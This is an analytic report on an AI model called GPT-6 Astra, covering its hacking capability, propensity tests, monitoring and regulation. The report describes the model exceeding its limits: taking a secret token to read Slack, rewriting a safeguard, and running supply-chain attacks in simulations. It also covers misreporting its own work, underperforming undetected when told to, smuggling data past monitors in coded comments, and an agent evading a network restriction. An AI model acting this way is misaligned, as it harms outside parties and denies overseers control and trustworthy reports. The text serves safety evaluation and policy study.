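Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two zero-days in the process. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that began when a browser opened a web page and ended with Astra running commands on the computer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the company that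 supplied Anthropic's test environment, also reports that Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

A test that AISI published on 1 December supports the same conclusion. Its Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional research company, with no deliberately planted way in, and each agent had to take administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

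The test conditions favoured the attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that automatic protection was running but nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration mistake let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results don't apply to public versions with their safeguards on. AISI had also asked the agents to break into the network, so their perfect scores are evidence of capability but not of propensity.

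A capability threshold can also miss a model that does harm. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the High level, the framework's rule about safeguards during development didn't apply to it. But it powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Astra had no part in the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack and Astra's growing skill as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

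Once Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI also changed who could use its capabilities and how their use was overseen. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. For everyone else, a monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and halts work that looks unauthorised. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may then have to review the action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

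### Whether Astra keeps to its limits

OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious person could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. Greater capability makes both more serious, but the likelihood of unauthorised actions depends on the model's propensity to take them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, describes several tests of this, including one based on the July attack. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the software around each test. Reaching this flag took about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, but the agent had no permission to attack that software. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and never went after the planted flag.

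In another test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Each model took over at the same point in the work, another AI model simulated the tools, and a monitor flagged misbehavior. Apollo Research also tested Astra, giving it a simulated research task and checking whether it falsified data labels.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag | Attacking the surrounding software | 55.4% | 0% |
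| Access refused during office work | Looking for a way round the refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Workplace tasks, no policy on asking first | Unauthorised purchases, leaks and other unintended results | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with a policy on when to ask | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Message board with improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | A serious flag from the monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |
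| Apollo's research task | Falsifying labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra did better on every test. In the workplace tasks, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when it had to ask for approval more than halved its failures, without any change to the model.

Even a low rate can matter at scale. At the same rate, Astra would draw about 630 serious flags across a million coding tasks. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without permission, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that was blocking changes the user had asked for. Astra also drew more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

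OpenAI calls the planted-flag test limited evidence about other tasks because it covers only two services. Apollo had three days for its tests, and about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI got nearly the opposite result when it tested Astra before release. It checked whether the model would attack outsiders during a hacking test, as other agents had done in real incidents. According to the system card, each scenario included a difficult challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access that appeared to be on by accident. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people install.

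Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on it. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) describes a typical attack. Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and submitted the code under invented identities. Sometimes it first made harmless contributions to win trust, or argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger.

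None of this touched a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated everything the agent did and saw. AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

The 29.2% rate doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use, because most users don't give an agent a nearly impossible hacking problem and the released version has its classifiers on. The rate also varies with the test. In earlier AISI figures reported in the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%.

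Clearer limits on permission made a large difference. When AISI said more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the rate fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. In the later results, AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the attacks therefore happened when the instructions were vague about scope, and a developer could avoid many of them by writing clearer instructions. But clear instructions can't replace a barrier, because Astra still broke an explicit limit in about 8% of runs on those ten scenarios.

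Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that no person had written the message. A person answering those requests could have refused them, so part of the measured risk comes from the lack of oversight in the test. An agent that asks for permission gives people a chance to stop it, but many companies use agents so that nobody has to be available to answer.

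The main doubt about the results is whether Astra attacked because it thought that nothing was real. In its reasoning, it often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that the target is fake, the test is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real targets. However, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published its malicious package after wrongly concluding that the real internet was a simulation. An agent that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are fake is safe only if it never mistakes real surroundings for fake ones. AISI concludes that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

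In OpenAI's planted-flag test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in more than half of runs and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards and gave the model a very hard hacking problem. The forbidden target was part of the test's own software in OpenAI's version and an outside project in AISI's. Astra may have learned to leave the first kind alone without learning a general rule about staying within its task. OpenAI also counted substantial attempts, while AISI's 29.2% figure includes only completed attacks, so a less capable model with the same propensity to attack would score lower on AISI's measure.

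OpenAI knew about AISI's early results when it released Astra, and published them in the system card. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. AISI agrees that the standard safeguards are meant to block this behavior, but warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### Monitoring gets harder as behavior improves

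Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests of propensity, but OpenAI found that a monitor reading its chain of thought was substantially worse at detecting misbehavior. Astra writes shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and can do more without writing any. When OpenAI told it to underperform, it did so without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

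This weakens one of the better results in the table, the fall in serious flags from 73 to 34 on the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI judged those tasks by reading each model's chain of thought, and Astra puts less incriminating material there, so some of the fall may mean only that Astra is harder to read. The planted-flag result doesn't have this problem, because an attack on the surrounding software is visible in what the model does.

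Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's attempts at concealment were easier to spot. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and picture captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding information but no less inclined to hide it. Monitors will lose this advantage if a later model has the same inclination and more skill.

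Oversight also depends on how quickly people respond. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was far faster than its response in July. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

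### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint notes that the model's greater power wasn't the whole problem. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so high capability alone did not rule out a release.

OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which makes oversight harder because a user who believes a false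 report has no reason to step in.

The model had also become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. So although capability and propensity can vary independently, training that changes one may change the other. A user can't easily tell useful persistence from dangerous persistence until the agent meets an obstacle that someone put there deliberately.

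### Whether to regulate capability or control

Existing and proposed rules depend on different properties, and some depend on none of the four.

| Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Capability |
| OpenAI's standard for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Propensity to exceed its scope, and honest reporting |
| Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Capability |
| The American law against hacking | Permission, and whether the intruder meant to break in |
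| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Oversight |
| California's SB 53, on reporting incidents | How much harm an incident risks |

The case for regulating by capability is that regulators can test a model's capability before anything goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy leaves little doubt that it can break into such a network. Its propensity to attack the wrong target is much less certain, since the measured rate was 0% in one test and 29.2% in another. Propensity can also change after a regulator has approved a model. More training or a vaguer prompt can alter it, and OpenAI saw the effect of more training with GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who stole the weights could train the model to ignore all limits, and a criminal who got past its safeguards could use its skills however well it normally behaved.

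People who would rather regulate control than capability reply that being able to do harm isn't misconduct. The skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find the network's flaws before a criminal does. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will slow some defensive security work. A rule based only on capability would also treat careful and careless developers alike, and could let a developer leave a less capable model unsupervised, which is roughly what happened in July.

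Capability is also harder to measure than its supporters suggest. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or help from a person might have improved the Zero Energy results, so a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Astra can also underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, at least when told to. If a model did this in a licensing test, the regulator would underestimate its abilities.

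A regulator could use capability to decide how much evidence a developer must provide, and then judge the model on its propensity, permissions and oversight. Road law combines the two approaches in a similar way. Drivers of heavy lorries need a special licence because of the damage a lorry can do, while the rules against dangerous driving apply to everyone. Some duties, such as monitoring agents that can reach the internet, could apply below any capability threshold, since the July agents did serious damage without reaching the Critical level. OpenAI already does something like this voluntarily.

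A company can't judge its own safeguards independently. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to reduce risks "sufficiently", and a group of OpenAI's own leaders advises on whether they do. OpenAI has an interest in releasing its models, although it gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI's test shows the value of an outside check, because it found a behavior that OpenAI's planted-flag test had missed. But AISI knew what to look for because agents had already attacked real projects, and it says that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.
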